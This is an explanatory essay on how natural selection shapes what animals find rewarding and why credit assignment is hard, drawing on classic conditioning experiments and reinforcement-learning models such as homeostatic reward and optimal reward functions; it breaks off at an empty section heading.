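# How evolution grounds reward, and why it is hard to learn which past situations produced it

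## What reward and punishment are, and what a learner has to work out

Animals learn from what happens to them. A rat that finds food at the end of a passage takes that passage again, and a dog that burns its nose on a stove keeps away from stoves. Psychologists call the food a reward and the burn a punishment. Evolutionary biologists ask why food and burns have these effects, while psychologists and neuroscientists study how an animal learns what leads to food or a burn. Computer scientists work on the same problem in *reinforcement learning*, where a program improves by trial and error.

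Here, a *reward* is any outcome that makes the behaviour leading to it more likely, and a *punishment* is any outcome that makes it less likely. Nobody has to deliver the outcome, so a prick from a thorn can be a punishment. We can test whether something rewards an animal by watching whether the animal does more of what produced it. But "the rat presses the lever because pressing brings a reward" is circular and explains little if the pressing is the only evidence of reward. The usual solution is to test the same outcome on a different behaviour. If sugar water also gets the rat to turn left in a maze, we have evidence besides the lever pressing that it is a reward.

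A reward is a benefit that follows from an animal's decision about where to go, or whether to leave a safe place, and that affects its next decision. *What Can Different Brains Do with Reward?* (2011), a chapter on the evolution of the brain, contrasts animals with plants. A plant benefits from water, but water is not a reward for it, because a plant doesn't move about and has no such decisions to make. Animals have to make them because moving takes energy and is dangerous.

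Reward has its evolutionary basis in *fitness*, an organism's expected contribution of genes to later generations, including its effects on relatives where relevant. Because fitness is an expected value, a healthy young bird killed by lightning still had high fitness. No animal can observe its own fitness, but it can taste sugar, which is rewarding because ancestors that sought it out tended to leave more descendants. Reward is only loosely tied to fitness. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike remarked more than a century ago that overeating and alcohol satisfy people well past the point of doing them any good.

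A *primary reward*, such as a sweet taste or warmth, works without any learning, as does a primary punisher, such as pain. A *secondary reward* is an event that has become rewarding because it predicts a primary one. For example, the sound of a tin opener becomes rewarding to a cat once the cat has learned that food follows it.

### Pavlov's dogs and Thorndike's cats

The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov studied how one event comes to predict another. He moved the opening of a dog's salivary duct to the outside of its cheek so that he could measure the saliva. From birth, any dog salivates within a second or two of getting food in its mouth. *Conditioned Reflexes* (Pavlov, 1927) describes how he repeatedly started a metronome and fed the dog straight afterwards. After several repetitions, the ticking alone made saliva flow after nine seconds. Eleven drops fell within 45 seconds, and the dog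 licked its lips and turned to where the food usually appeared. Even the response to the sight of meat depended on learning. A researcher named Zitovich raised puppies on milk alone, and they produced no saliva when he first showed them bread or meat. They began to do so only after eating such food several times. The order of events also mattered. A smell of vanillin that came five to ten seconds after a squirt of acid in the mouth had no effect even after 427 pairings, whereas a different smell, presented before the acid, worked after 20.

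Thorndike studied how an outcome changes an action. In the 1890s he shut hungry cats in wooden boxes that opened when the cat clawed a loop, turned a button or pressed a lever, with food waiting outside. A cat new to the box bit, clawed and squeezed at everything until it hit the mechanism by accident. One cat took 160 seconds to escape on its first trial, 30 on its second, 90 on its third and seven on its 24th and last. The times fell unevenly, as one would expect if the useful movement was gradually replacing the useless ones. One box had no mechanism. Thorndike freed the cat whenever it happened to lick itself, and the cats learned to lick. He concluded that responses closely followed by satisfaction become more likely to recur in the same situation, and those closely followed by discomfort become less likely. He called this the *law of effect*, a name that first appeared in print in 1905,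 according to Hearst (1999) in *After the Puzzle Boxes*.

The metronome is a *cue*, a stimulus or feature of a situation that may predict an outcome. The dog and the cat acquire an *association*, a learned link by which a cue or an action calls up an outcome, its value or a response. The definition is broad because researchers have disagreed about what the link joins. Thorndike, as Hearst stresses, thought it ran from the box to the movement and that satisfaction only strengthened it, so the cat came to feel like clawing the loop rather than to expect fish.

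Animal behavior doesn't divide as neatly as the two textbook procedures, in which Pavlov's dog got food whatever it did and Thorndike's cat had to earn its release. Lewon and Domjan (2026), in *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, describe experiments in which a small disc on the wall lit up and grain followed, whether or not the pigeon did anything. Of 70 pigeons, 68 pecked the lit disc at some point in 160 trials. In a later experiment, a peck cancelled the grain on that trial, yet nine of ten birds kept pecking. The law of effect alone predicts that such pecking should die out. The pecking makes more sense if the light had become a cue for food and the birds pecked at it as they would at food.

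### One number for good and bad, and a total for the future

Formulas can conveniently represent reward and punishment as a single number that is positive for reward and negative for punishment. *Frustration due to reward prediction error*, a book chapter on learning in animals and machines, gives the example of a cleaning robot that receives a positive number when it disposes of dust and a negative one when it tries to throw away household items.

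Thorndike came to think that, in animals, punishment is not simply reward with the sign reversed. Around 1930 he let chicks choose among three alleys. One led to a minute of grain and the company of other chicks, and each of the others led to 30 seconds of confinement. Reward strengthened a choice, but punishment seemed to have almost no effect, so he withdrew the half of his law that said punishment weakens behaviour. Hearst doubts that the comparison was fair. Thirty seconds of confinement is a mild penalty compared with the reward of food and company, and after a punishment chicks were often reluctant to enter any alley, which Thorndike did not count. Later work showed that punishment can suppress behaviour quite effectively if it is severe enough. A single number, positive for reward and negative for punishment, is still useful for recording both, but values of equal size need not have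 equal effects on an animal.

*Value* is a different quantity from reward. It is the total future reward that a learner expects from a situation or an action, usually with later reward counted for less. Bech, Crochet and colleagues (2023), in *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*, write it as

$$V_t = E\left(r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots\right)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at time $t$, $E$ is the average over everything that might happen, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly rewards lose weight the further ahead they are. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a guaranteed reward of 10 three steps ahead adds $0.9^3 \times 10$, or about 7.3, to the value of the present moment. A punishment of the same size subtracts the same amount.

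*Frustration due to reward prediction error* illustrates the difference between reward and value with a grid of squares that has a reward of 10 at the right-hand edge and punishments along the top and bottom. Most squares yield no reward, but they still have values, which are higher close to the reward and lower close to the punishments. An agent that knows these values does not have to plan a route, because it can repeatedly step to the neighbouring square with the highest value. A stretch of riverbank can have value for a bird in the same sense, even though the riverbank itself is not food. Learners can acquire such values by correcting a prediction whenever the outcome differs from it.

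### The bird and the berry

Suppose a foraging bird comes to a stream early one morning and finds a bush with red berries of a kind it has never seen. Another bird is feeding nearby. The first bird eats a berry, which tastes slightly bitter. It then drinks, bathes, chases off a rival, eats some caterpillars and some familiar seeds, hides from a hawk, and does twenty other things. In the afternoon it falls ill. The berry was poisonous, and the bird could recognise the next one by its colour. But the bird knows neither fact, and has only its illness and a memory of a long day, perhaps a patchy one, to learn from.

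The bird has to find out when the cause occurred and which feature of that moment was the cause or a reliable sign of it: the colour, the taste, the place, the time of day or the company. Twenty-one events with five features each give 105 candidates. If combinations of features also count, such as berries being both red and bitter, each event has 31 candidates and the total rises to 651. The bird has only one illness as evidence for choosing among them.

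The bird is worse off if it blames the wrong thing for its illness. If it blames the stream, it gives up a good place to drink and eats the next red berry it finds in a hedge. If it blames its companion, it loses the benefits of feeding in company and is no safer. If it blames the caterpillars, which it ate closer to the illness, it gives up a good food. If it blames all kinds of red berries, it avoids the poison but may go hungry in a month when the harmless ones are ripe.

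*Credit assignment* is working out which earlier events, actions or features were responsible for a good or bad outcome. *Temporal credit assignment* is working out which moment in the past mattered, and *structural credit assignment* is working out which feature of the situation did. Stolyarova (2018), in *Solving the Credit Assignment Problem With the Prefrontal Cortex*, discusses them separately but points out that brains outside the laboratory often face both problems at once. The berry is an example. Even if the bird knew that the trouble began at the stream in the morning, it would still not know whether to avoid red things or streams.

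Computer scientists often use "structural" in a somewhat different sense. Tavakoli, in *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning*, uses it for the question of which component or internal decision of the learner deserves the credit for an action's outcome. The bird has this problem too. Something in its brain has to change if it is to behave differently tomorrow, but only some of the enormous number of connections between its nerve cells had anything to do with eating the berry.

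*Information uncertainty influences learning strategy from sequentially delayed rewards* (Maulhardt, Solway and Charpentier, 2026) traces the problem to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who named it the credit assignment problem in a 1961 paper on steps toward artificial intelligence. Minsky had games such as chess in mind. A chess program gets a clear result at the end, a win or a loss, but it makes a vast number of internal decisions along the way and has to work out which of them to make more often. One could divide the credit equally, a millionth each for a million decisions, but Minsky saw that this works only where the decisions contribute more or less independently, and that a machine built that way solves only weak problems. He favoured breaking the task into parts, so that the program could succeed at each one. Sutton's doctoral thesis, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement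 Learning* (1984), was about the timing problem. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes credit assignment as the longstanding challenge of associating actions with their long-term consequences.

Maulhardt and colleagues also give an everyday example. If a dinner guest praises the seasoning, the cook knows what to repeat, but if the guest only says "great dinner!", the cook has to guess. An upset stomach similarly leaves a person to guess what caused it.

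The animals in the classic experiments had far more help than this. Thorndike's cats got out as soon as they hit the loop, and they could try again. The cat that took 160 seconds at first tried 24 more times. Pavlov's dogs got food soon after they heard the metronome. Pavlov also found that footsteps, street cries, shadows and even the experimenter's blinking disturbed his results, so he had a laboratory built with a trench around it and soundproof compartments inside. This gave him cleaner measurements, but it also removed most of the other things a dog might have wrongly linked to the food. Bech and colleagues write that learning from reward is hard for a brain in ordinary conditions because the reward comes after the action, the animal is constantly moving and taking in information through several senses, and primary rewards are rare. The bird at the stream faces all of these difficulties,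 with punishment in place of reward.

### Why it punishes, how the cause is found, and whether it is felt

The bird's afternoon raises three questions that people often confuse. The first, why illness acts as a punishment at all, is about the bird's ancestors. The second, how the bird connects the illness with the berry, is about a mechanism at work within one lifetime. The third, whether the bird feels sick, is about experience, and answering either of the other two does not settle it.

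The agent in the grid of squares gets a reward of 10 at the right-hand edge because a programmer typed 10, so evolution doesn't explain why that edge is rewarding. But the agent's learning rule could be much the same as one at work in an animal, and we can describe that rule completely without deciding whether the agent feels anything.

Pavlov and Thorndike, who founded the experimental tradition, both tried to keep feelings out of their work. Pavlov measured saliva partly because observers are less likely to imagine what a dog is thinking when they measure its saliva than when they watch it move. Thorndike defined "satisfaction" by behaviour, as a state that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to bring about or keep. He also believed that reward works automatically, without the learner noticing. In one experiment he asked people which of two cards had the longer lines. The lines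 were equal, but he said "right" whenever the chosen card had a small inkblot. People who insisted that they were judging by length still came to pick the cards with the blot. Hearst reports that later researchers seriously question whether learners in many such experiments are really unaware of the rule. Even if they were unaware of it, that would show only that they had not noticed what caused the reward. They all heard the word "right" and may well have been pleased by it.

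In mammals, brief changes in the level of dopamine, a chemical messenger between nerve cells, carry information about the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got. *Frustration due to reward prediction error* attributes the feeling of pleasure mainly to other messengers, the opioids. Many people take dopamine to be the chemical of pleasure because of its link to reward, but the paper considers this probably a mistake. If so, the signal an animal learns from and the feeling that accompanies it are at least partly distinct, even within one brain.

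Writers use the word *valence*, the positive or negative character of a state, both for the effect a state has on behaviour and for how the state feels. If the bird never touches a red berry again, its illness had negative valence in the behavioural sense, but the avoidance alone does not show that the illness felt bad.

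## How natural selection determines what is rewarding

Nothing in the chemistry of sugar makes it a reward. A learner could treat a sweet taste as neutral or as a punishment, and the rest of its learning machinery would work just as well. If the programmer of the grid of squares had typed −10 instead of 10, the agent would have learned to avoid the right-hand edge. Likewise, a cut changes the arrangement of some cells, and it acts as a punishment only in an animal whose nervous system responds to it in a particular way.

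Nervous systems vary in how they respond to the same stimulus. Suppose that in an ancestral population, a sweet taste strengthened the behaviour that led to it in only some individuals, and that this difference was partly heritable. Sweet fruit is rich in energy, so the individuals that learned to go back to it ate better and, on average, left more surviving offspring, which tended to inherit the same response. After enough generations, nearly every member of the population found sweet things rewarding, without having to know anything about energy or descendants. Selection similarly favoured individuals that stopped doing what had injured them, because those that continued left fewer descendants.

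Staddon (2016) writes in *Reward and punishment* that for evolution, "good and bad boil down to values of inclusive Darwinian fitness", where "inclusive" means that effects on relatives count. For an individual animal, good and bad correspond to reward and punishment, which Staddon describes as situations better or worse than the current one. Reward covers more than the reduction of hunger, thirst or the sex drive, which the early behaviourists had hoped would explain it. Even rats explore unfamiliar places, and a rat that gets a mild shock from a lever tends to go back and try it again.

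### Goals instead of fixed actions

Genes can also influence behaviour without any reward. For example, the single-celled organism *Euglena* swims towards light, and chicks peck at small grains. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, Rolls (2025) counts a stimulus as a reward only if the animal will perform an arbitrary action to get it, so he does not count such fixed responses as rewarded behaviour. If we can train a rat to either raise or lower its tail for food, the food is a reward, because no built-in connection between food and tail explains the movement.

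Rolls argues that genes mostly specify goals of this kind and leave the actions to learning. One reason is that specifying goals takes less genetic information than specifying actions. If a species ate 30 foods in 20 kinds of place, and each combination needed a different movement, fixed responses would require 600 separate rules. A few rewarding tastes and a general ability to learn could replace those rules, and would still work when the animal came across a 31st food. Goals also make behavior more flexible, because an animal can try something else when its usual action fails.

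The same goal can also motivate an animal before the outcome and, in Rolls's theory, produce an emotional state afterwards, so genes need to specify only one set of rewards and punishers for both motivation and emotion. Rewards on a similar scale can compete with each other. An animal should choose water over food when a shortage of water is the greater threat to its fitness, and Rolls holds that evolution has to set the strength of each reward so that the animal makes such choices according to fitness.

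Rolls estimates that there are roughly 100 primary rewards and punishers, including sweet and salty tastes, pain, pleasant touch and acceptance by a group, but accepts that some items on the list may be learned. Genes don't need to supply a separate reward for every vitamin, because animals can learn some appetites. The economic argument is strongest where there are many ways to reach a goal and mistakes do little harm. An animal with a reflex to pull its foot out of a fire would be better off than one that had to learn this by trial and error, and animals do have such reflexes.

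### How rewarding something should be

In *An evolutionary model of reinforcer value*, Borgstede derives a formula for how rewarding a particular food should be, which Rolls's theory does not give. "Reinforcer value" means how strongly something rewards, not *value* in the sense of total expected future reward.

The model starts with an animal that divides a fixed amount of time among several behaviours. Its quantities are:

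- $b_i$, the share of time the animal spends on behaviour $i$. The shares add up to 1.
- $\Pi$, the rate of some event that affects survival or reproduction, such as finding food.
- $c_y$, the rate at which the animal produces offspring of class $y$, where a class might be an age or a size. Borgstede treats an animal that survives to the next time step as having produced one "offspring", its own older self, so $c_y$ covers both survival and births.
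- $v_y$, the *reproductive value* of an individual in class $y$, meaning its expected long-term contribution to the population.

Fitness $W$ is the number of offspring of each class, weighted by their reproductive value:

$$W = \sum_y c_y v_y$$

Now let the animal spend slightly more time on behaviour $i$. The event rate changes by $p = \partial \Pi / \partial b_i$ per unit of extra time, where the symbol $\partial$ marks a small change in one quantity with everything else held fixed. Each unit of change in the event rate then changes survival and births by $\pi_y = \partial c_y / \partial \Pi$. Borgstede defines the reinforcer value of the extra time as the product of these effects, weighted by reproductive value:

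$$r(b_i) = p \sum_y v_y \pi_y$$

By the definition of fitness, $v_y$ is the change in $W$ per unit change in $c_y$. Substituting this and applying the chain rule of calculus gives

$$r(b_i) = \frac{\partial \Pi}{\partial b_i} \sum_y \frac{\partial c_y}{\partial \Pi} \frac{\partial W}{\partial c_y} = \frac{\partial W}{\partial b_i}$$

The reinforcer value of extra time spent on a behaviour therefore equals its expected marginal effect on fitness. Suppose another hour at the stream brings a bird two more caterpillars, each caterpillar raises its chance of surviving to next year by 0.001, and a bird alive next year has a reproductive value of 3. The hour then adds 2 × 0.001 × 3 = 0.006 to the bird's expected fitness. If the hour also carries a 1% chance of meeting a hawk, which would lower the bird's chance of survival by 0.5, we subtract 0.01 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.015. The total is −0.009, so the extra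 hour should be punishing overall.

Borgstede's example has two food patches. Food is plentiful but poor in the first, and scarce but nutritious in the second. The animal finds food in patch $i$ at a rate of $a_i b_i/(a_i + b_i)$, where a larger $a_i$ means more abundant food. A food rate of $f_i$ contributes $f_i/(s_i + f_i)$ to survival, where a smaller $s_i$ means that less food makes the same contribution. Borgstede sets $a_1 = 0.8$, $s_1 = 0.95$, $a_2 = 0.2$ and $s_2 = 0.1$. Both patches affect survival to the same next age, so reproductive value cancels out of the comparison. If an extra minute adds more to survival in one patch than in the other, the animal can gain by moving time there, so at the best division of time an extra minute adds the same amount in both.

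That happens when the animal spends 58.5% of its time in the first patch. The *matching law*, a rule from laboratory research on choice, predicts instead that animals divide their time in proportion to the rate of reward from each option, which here means 80%. Borgstede's equations give these results for the two divisions:

| | 80% in patch 1 | 58.5% in patch 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Total food rate | 0.50 | 0.47 |
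| Total contribution to survival | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Worth of extra time in patch 1 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Worth of extra time in patch 2 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

The animal in the right-hand column is more likely to survive, although an observer who counted only food would think it was choosing badly. The model also implies that an event that improves fertility should be more rewarding to an animal in good condition, and one that improves survival should be more rewarding to an animal in bad condition.

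Borgstede assumes that learning maximises reward and selection maximises fitness, and derives what reward would have to be for both to hold. The derivation does not show that real rewards have these strengths. The model leaves out effects on relatives and assumes that rewards add up, which may fail for things like food and water that cannot replace each other. Its data on choices come from simulations.

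### Reward and the needs of the body

No animal can calculate its marginal fitness, but it can sense the state of its body. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define reward in terms of that state. Each variable that the body regulates, such as temperature or blood glucose, has a current level $h_i$ and a *setpoint* $h_i^*$, its ideal level. The *drive* $D$ measures how far the whole body is from its setpoints:

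$$D(H) = \sqrt[m]{\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n}$$

$H$ stands for all the current levels together, and $m$ and $n$ are constants that determine how heavily large deviations count. If an outcome changes the levels by $K$, its reward is the resulting fall in drive:

$$r = D(H) - D(H + K)$$

Suppose that $n = 4$, $m = 2$, and a meal supplies 4 units of energy. For an animal 10 units short, the meal lowers the drive from 100 to 36, a reward of 64. For an animal 5 units short, the reward is 24. If the animal is only 1 unit short, the meal takes it 3 units past the setpoint and the reward is −8, a punishment. If the first animal is also 10 units short of water, its reward from the meal falls to about 35. These results fit evidence that hunger makes food more rewarding and that one strong need weakens the appeal of things that satisfy another.

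Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximises this kind of reward also keeps its deviations from the setpoints as small as possible over time, provided it discounts later rewards. Without discounting, total reward would depend only on the starting and final states of the body. An animal could let itself get dangerously cold without losing any total reward, as long as it warmed up again by the end.

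Thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that sent the same amount straight to the stomach. This is evidence against an older theory, in which reducing a need was itself the reward. Rolls cites similar findings with food as evidence that the reward is the taste, not the reduction in hunger. Keramati and Gutkin reply that the brain estimates from taste and smell how much a food or drink will reduce a need, and calculates the reward from that estimate. Water that the animal cannot taste then has an estimated benefit of zero. Both views fit the stomach experiments, so a better test would be whether a large helping becomes punishing when it would take the animal past its setpoint, as Keramati and Gutkin predict.

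The homeostatic theory explains why salt is more rewarding to an animal that lacks it, but not why the setpoint for salt is where it is. Keramati and Gutkin treat the setpoints, along with $m$ and $n$, as free parameters that evolution fixes. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, object that natural selection needs explaining too, because it presupposes organisms that maintain and reproduce themselves. They are right that selection cannot explain how the first such organisms arose, but a taste for sugar arose in animals that were already reproducing, so its origin is a separate problem.

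### Rewards from dealing with others

Borgstede's model leaves out social behaviour, where the result of an action depends on what somebody else does. Dridi and Akçay (2017), in *Learning to Cooperate*, studied how rewards might evolve there. Their simulated animals meet in pairs and repeatedly choose whether to help each other. If, for example, a helper loses 1 and its partner gains 3, each animal gains 2 when both help and nothing when neither does. These payoffs make the game a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which an animal always gains more in a single round by refusing, although both would do better if both helped than if both refused.

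These payoffs determine how many offspring an animal has, but the animal doesn't learn from them directly. Its genes assign a reward or punishment of any size to each of the four outcomes, and the animal learns from these rewards and punishments by trial and error. A pair settles on an outcome permanently only if both animals find it rewarding. Dridi and Akçay then let mutation and selection change the rewards.

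Animals that found mutual help rewarding and being exploited punishing often did well, because they could learn to help each other and to refuse a selfish partner. They could invade a population in which only refusing was rewarding, because they did no worse against its members and sometimes benefited from helping each other. Animals that found it rewarding to help regardless of what the partner did were easy to exploit, and persisted only under special conditions. Selfish rewards never disappeared. They made up about 15 to 20% of the simulated history when pairs met for 150 rounds, and were the most common type when pairs met for only ten rounds, which left too little time to learn whom to refuse.

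On average, mutual refusal evolved to be the most rewarding of the four outcomes, although its payoff ranked third. An animal that finds mutual refusal rewarding settles into it with a selfish partner, and so avoids being exploited over the whole series of meetings. Selection acts on a reward through the behaviour an animal learns from it, so the reward's size need not match the benefit of the single event that triggers it.

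### Sugar, side effects and just-so stories

Natural selection could work only with *proxies*, things an animal can sense that correlated with fitness in its ancestors' environment. Sweetness was a good proxy for useful energy when it came mostly from fruit. Now that cheap sweets are plentiful, people eat refined sugar in quantities that harm them, and evolution has had little time to adjust. Animals also seek out saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories. Keramati and Gutkin explain this as an overestimate of how far saccharin will meet the body's needs.

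Keramati and Gutkin also simulated overeating by giving very tasty food a bonus reward that did not depend on need. Agents with ordinary food ate until they reached the setpoint and stayed there, while those with the tasty food settled above it, even though both foods had the same nutritional content. They added the bonus by hand, so the simulation shows how such a bonus would lead to overeating but not why brains would have one.

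Explaining every harmful reward as a mismatch with the modern world is risky. Borgstede argues that experiments count against reward maximisation only if they resemble the environment in which the species evolved, and that many probably don't. This is reasonable, but it could be used to dismiss any experiment that contradicts reward maximisation. To test a mismatch explanation, we need evidence about the ancestral environment that doesn't come from the behaviour being explained.

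Some rewards may never have helped anyone's ancestors. The appeal of saccharin, for example, is a by-product of a response to sugar. Chance can also spread a trait, and a trait can persist after selection on it has weakened. Hamidi and Deacon point out that such non-adaptive processes are part of standard evolutionary theory. These processes are compatible with the selection argument, which explains why rewards broadly correlated with fitness and does not require every reward to have been useful. But we cannot infer that selection favoured a reward just because it exists.

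Like the explanation of why the rat presses its lever, the evolutionary account can be accused of circularity. Saying that rewards are what raised fitness explains little if our only evidence about fitness is what animals find rewarding. Borgstede avoids this problem by defining reinforcer value through survival and reproduction, which biologists can estimate without watching the animal choose. Keramati and Gutkin start from the body's stability, which is also observable. In both cases, one can calculate how rewarding something should be and then check whether the animal's behavior matches.

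Critics also complain that evolutionary explanations are *just-so stories*, plausible but untested, and some are. Rolls suggests that animals find novelty rewarding because exploration takes their genes into environments where they might do better than their rivals. But exploring also helps animals find food and escape routes, and we cannot tell which benefit mattered just from seeing that rats explore. An explanation is more than a story if it makes a prediction that could well be wrong. Borgstede's model, for example, would fail if researchers measured how two foods affect survival in a species' natural environment and the animals' choices there did not fit those effects. The general argument that selection shaped rewards is much better supported than most accounts of particular rewards, because it requires only that animals differ heritably in what they find rewarding and that these differences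 affect reproduction.

### Why an evolved reward need not be good

Even a reward that still raises fitness may be bad for the animal that pursues it. Fitness depends on how many offspring an animal and its relatives have, and a shorter or more painful life can increase that number. A male that fights for mates may be injured and die young, yet father more offspring than one that avoids fighting. If he finds fighting rewarding, selection can explain why, but that does not mean fighting is good for him.

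An evolved reward is not necessarily morally right. Staddon uses "good" and "bad" to explain behaviour, and he contrasts this use with the older philosophical question of what is good in itself. He quotes the philosopher G. E. Moore, who held that no other property is shared by all good things and only by them. If Moore was right, "good" cannot just mean "fitness-raising". Even if he was wrong, a reward's origin in selection does not make it morally better than another. In Dridi and Akçay's simulations, selection produced both animals that enjoyed mutual help and animals that enjoyed taking advantage of others.

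## Why fitness must be broken down into innate rewards and learned associations

Evolution selects rewards for their effect on fitness, but fitness itself cannot be an animal's only reward, because it gives an individual almost nothing to learn from. An animal that could learn from fitness directly would seem simpler. It would do more of whatever raised its fitness, and would need no taste for sugar or dislike of burns.

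### Why an animal cannot learn from its fitness

Animals have receptors for sugar, heat and damaged tissue, but none for fitness. Van Gerven (2017) similarly points out in *Computational Foundations of Natural Intelligence* that animals cannot directly sense how their behaviour affects their long-term survival.

Births come too late to serve as an animal's main reward signal, even though a parent can see its own young. A bird that hatches in spring may not breed until the following year, and by then it must already know how to feed itself and escape hawks. A bird that dies before breeding would never get any reward. Births are also an incomplete measure of fitness, which depends on whether the young go on to breed, and that may happen after the parent is dead. Death affects fitness more than almost anything else, but an animal can't learn from its own death. A burn or a stomach ache comes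 early enough for the animal to change its behaviour.

Even a bird that knew its final number of offspring could learn little from it about which choices had helped. Suppose the bird makes 100 choices a day for two years and leaves between 0 and 10 surviving young. That number has 11 possible values, so it carries less information than the answers to four yes-or-no questions, and the bird would have to use it to judge 73,000 choices. Luck would also account for much of the number.

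According to *Learning and evolution*, evolution gets one value per life, the number of offspring, while an individual constantly gets information through its senses, though this information is only a very indirect measure of how well it is doing. Natural selection can use one value per life because it acts on many individuals over many generations, so good and bad luck partly cancel out. An individual has only one life and needs to improve during it.

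The animal therefore needs some way to judge its results while it is still alive. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, argue that learning alone could not provide it. If an animal learned what to count as good, another evaluation would have to guide that learning, and if the animal had learned that evaluation too, it would have needed yet another to guide it. The series has to end in at least one evaluation that the animal did not learn. The argument doesn't cover every kind of learning, since an animal can learn that thunder follows lightning without judging either. But to decide what to do about the thunder, it has to treat some outcomes as better than others.

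### Why innate rewards are not enough

A bird's innate liking for sweetness takes effect only once the fruit is in its mouth. The bird has to learn which bush to fly to, and that the bush is bare in June. Its genes could not supply this information, because the bush did not exist when its ancestors were alive. The same is true of the local hawk's favourite perch, or of a food plant that has just spread into the area. Rolls estimates that there are a hundred or so primary rewards and punishers, but even these alone would leave most of an animal's surroundings without value.

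Learned associations let an animal use regularities that change too quickly for selection to build in. Fruit has been sweet for a very long time, so selection could make sweetness rewarding. But the location of fruit may stay the same for only a season, which is long enough for one bird to learn it and far too short for selection to act on. Once the bird has learned that a particular bush predicts fruit, the sight of that bush becomes a secondary reward and can attract the bird from a distance.

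### The best reward for a given learner

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this division into a mathematical problem. A *reward function* is a rule that assigns a reward to each situation a learner may be in. Which reward function would give a particular learner the highest fitness? Their answer, the *optimal reward function*, is

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in R}\; E_{M \sim P}\; E_{h \sim \langle A(r),\, M\rangle}\,\big[F(h)\big]$$

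Here $A$ is the learner, including its senses, memory and learning rule, and $R$ is the set of reward functions it could have. $M$ is an environment drawn from $P$, the range of environments the learner may face. When the learner uses reward function $r$ in environment $M$, it produces a life history $h$, whose fitness is $F(h)$. As before, $E$ stands for an average. To find $r^*$, we would give the learner each reward function in turn, let it live many lives in many environments, and keep the function with the highest average fitness.

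For example, suppose there are two equally common environments. One reward function leads to 10 offspring in the first and 2 in the second, an average of 6. Another leads to 7 in both. The second reward function is better on average, although it leads to fewer offspring in the first environment.

One member of $R$ is the *fitness-based* reward function, which gives a reward exactly when fitness goes up. The optimal reward function can't do worse, because the fitness-based one is among the candidates. We can't tell from the formula alone whether the optimal one does better.

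### Simulated animals that did better with other rewards

Singh, Lewis and Barto tested this with a simulated animal on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. The corners varied between lives but stayed the same during each life, which lasted 75,000 time steps. Eating kept the animal from being hungry for one step, and each step without hunger added one to its fitness. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but the animal could not eat while thirsty, and after a drink its thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 at every step.

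The experimenters tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. The best one gave 1.0 for being fed and thirsty, 0.5 for being fed and not thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry and not thirsty, and −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty. A drink therefore raised a hungry, thirsty animal's reward by 0.04 without changing its fitness. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst in this way, but some rewarded not being thirsty so much that the animal did not eat often enough.

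An animal rewarded only for eating could in principle learn that drinking makes meals possible. Singh, Lewis and colleagues explain in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* why an innate reward for drinking can still help. A fitness-based reward would be good enough if the animal had enough time in an unchanging environment and a learning rule that was sure to find the best behaviour eventually. But fitness depends on the animal's whole life, including the time it spends learning. Water is useful in every environment, so an innate reward for drinking saves each animal from having to discover that water is useful. The animal still has to learn how to reach water, because that differs from life to life.

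A second simulation had two boxes in place of the food and water. A closed box always contained food, but the food escaped unless the animal ate it in the step after opening the box. An open box closed again with a probability of 0.1 per step. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the animal did during those steps could raise its fitness. The best of 54,000 reward functions still gave a slightly higher reward for being hungry with a box half-open (−0.01) than for other hungry states (−0.05). Animals with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening boxes, so when the food appeared, they already knew how to reach the boxes and open them. Animals with the best fitness-based reward only began learning then. They also tended to wait beside one box until it closed, while the animals rewarded for half-open boxes ran back and forth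 between the two and ate more.

Singh and colleagues compare this playlike behavior with that of real animals that explore without any obvious benefit, such as monkeys that press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. The appeal of exploring is probably innate. If exploring were a secondary reward, attractive only because it once led to food, its appeal would fade when food stopped following it, but the appeal lasts. Children also explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn a link with food. On this view, exploring and eating are both primary rewards and differ only in how directly they lead to offspring.

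The third simulation had the largest gap. A bird lived on a grid of nine squares arranged as three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one of them. The bird could not see the worm until it reached it, and after the bird ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird learned a model of its surroundings from experience and used the model to plan. Its reward was a weighted sum of a term for eating and a term for novelty. The novelty term was $1 - 1/c$, where $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last made the same move from the same square.

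| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random moves) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

With the best weights, the bird earned a novelty reward of about 0.89 (0.989 × 0.9) for a move it had not made for ten steps, six times the reward for eating. The bird with the fitness-based reward did worse than one that moved at random. Its model could not represent that an eaten worm reappears elsewhere, so the bird expected food where it had eaten before and got stuck. The other bird had the same faulty model, but the reward for novelty kept it moving from corridor to corridor.

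The fitness-based reward had an advantage in these simulations that it could never have in nature, because the program registered every gain in fitness immediately. An animal that had to wait for grandchildren before it was rewarded would do even worse. But the experimenters chose which features the reward functions could respond to, and they included novelty because they expected it to help. The results therefore show that rewarding something other than fitness can produce more fitness, but not that evolution would find these particular rewards. Natural selection also can't test every possible reward function in turn, and *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards* notes that such an exhaustive search does not scale to larger problems even on a computer.

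### The gap depends on the learner's limits

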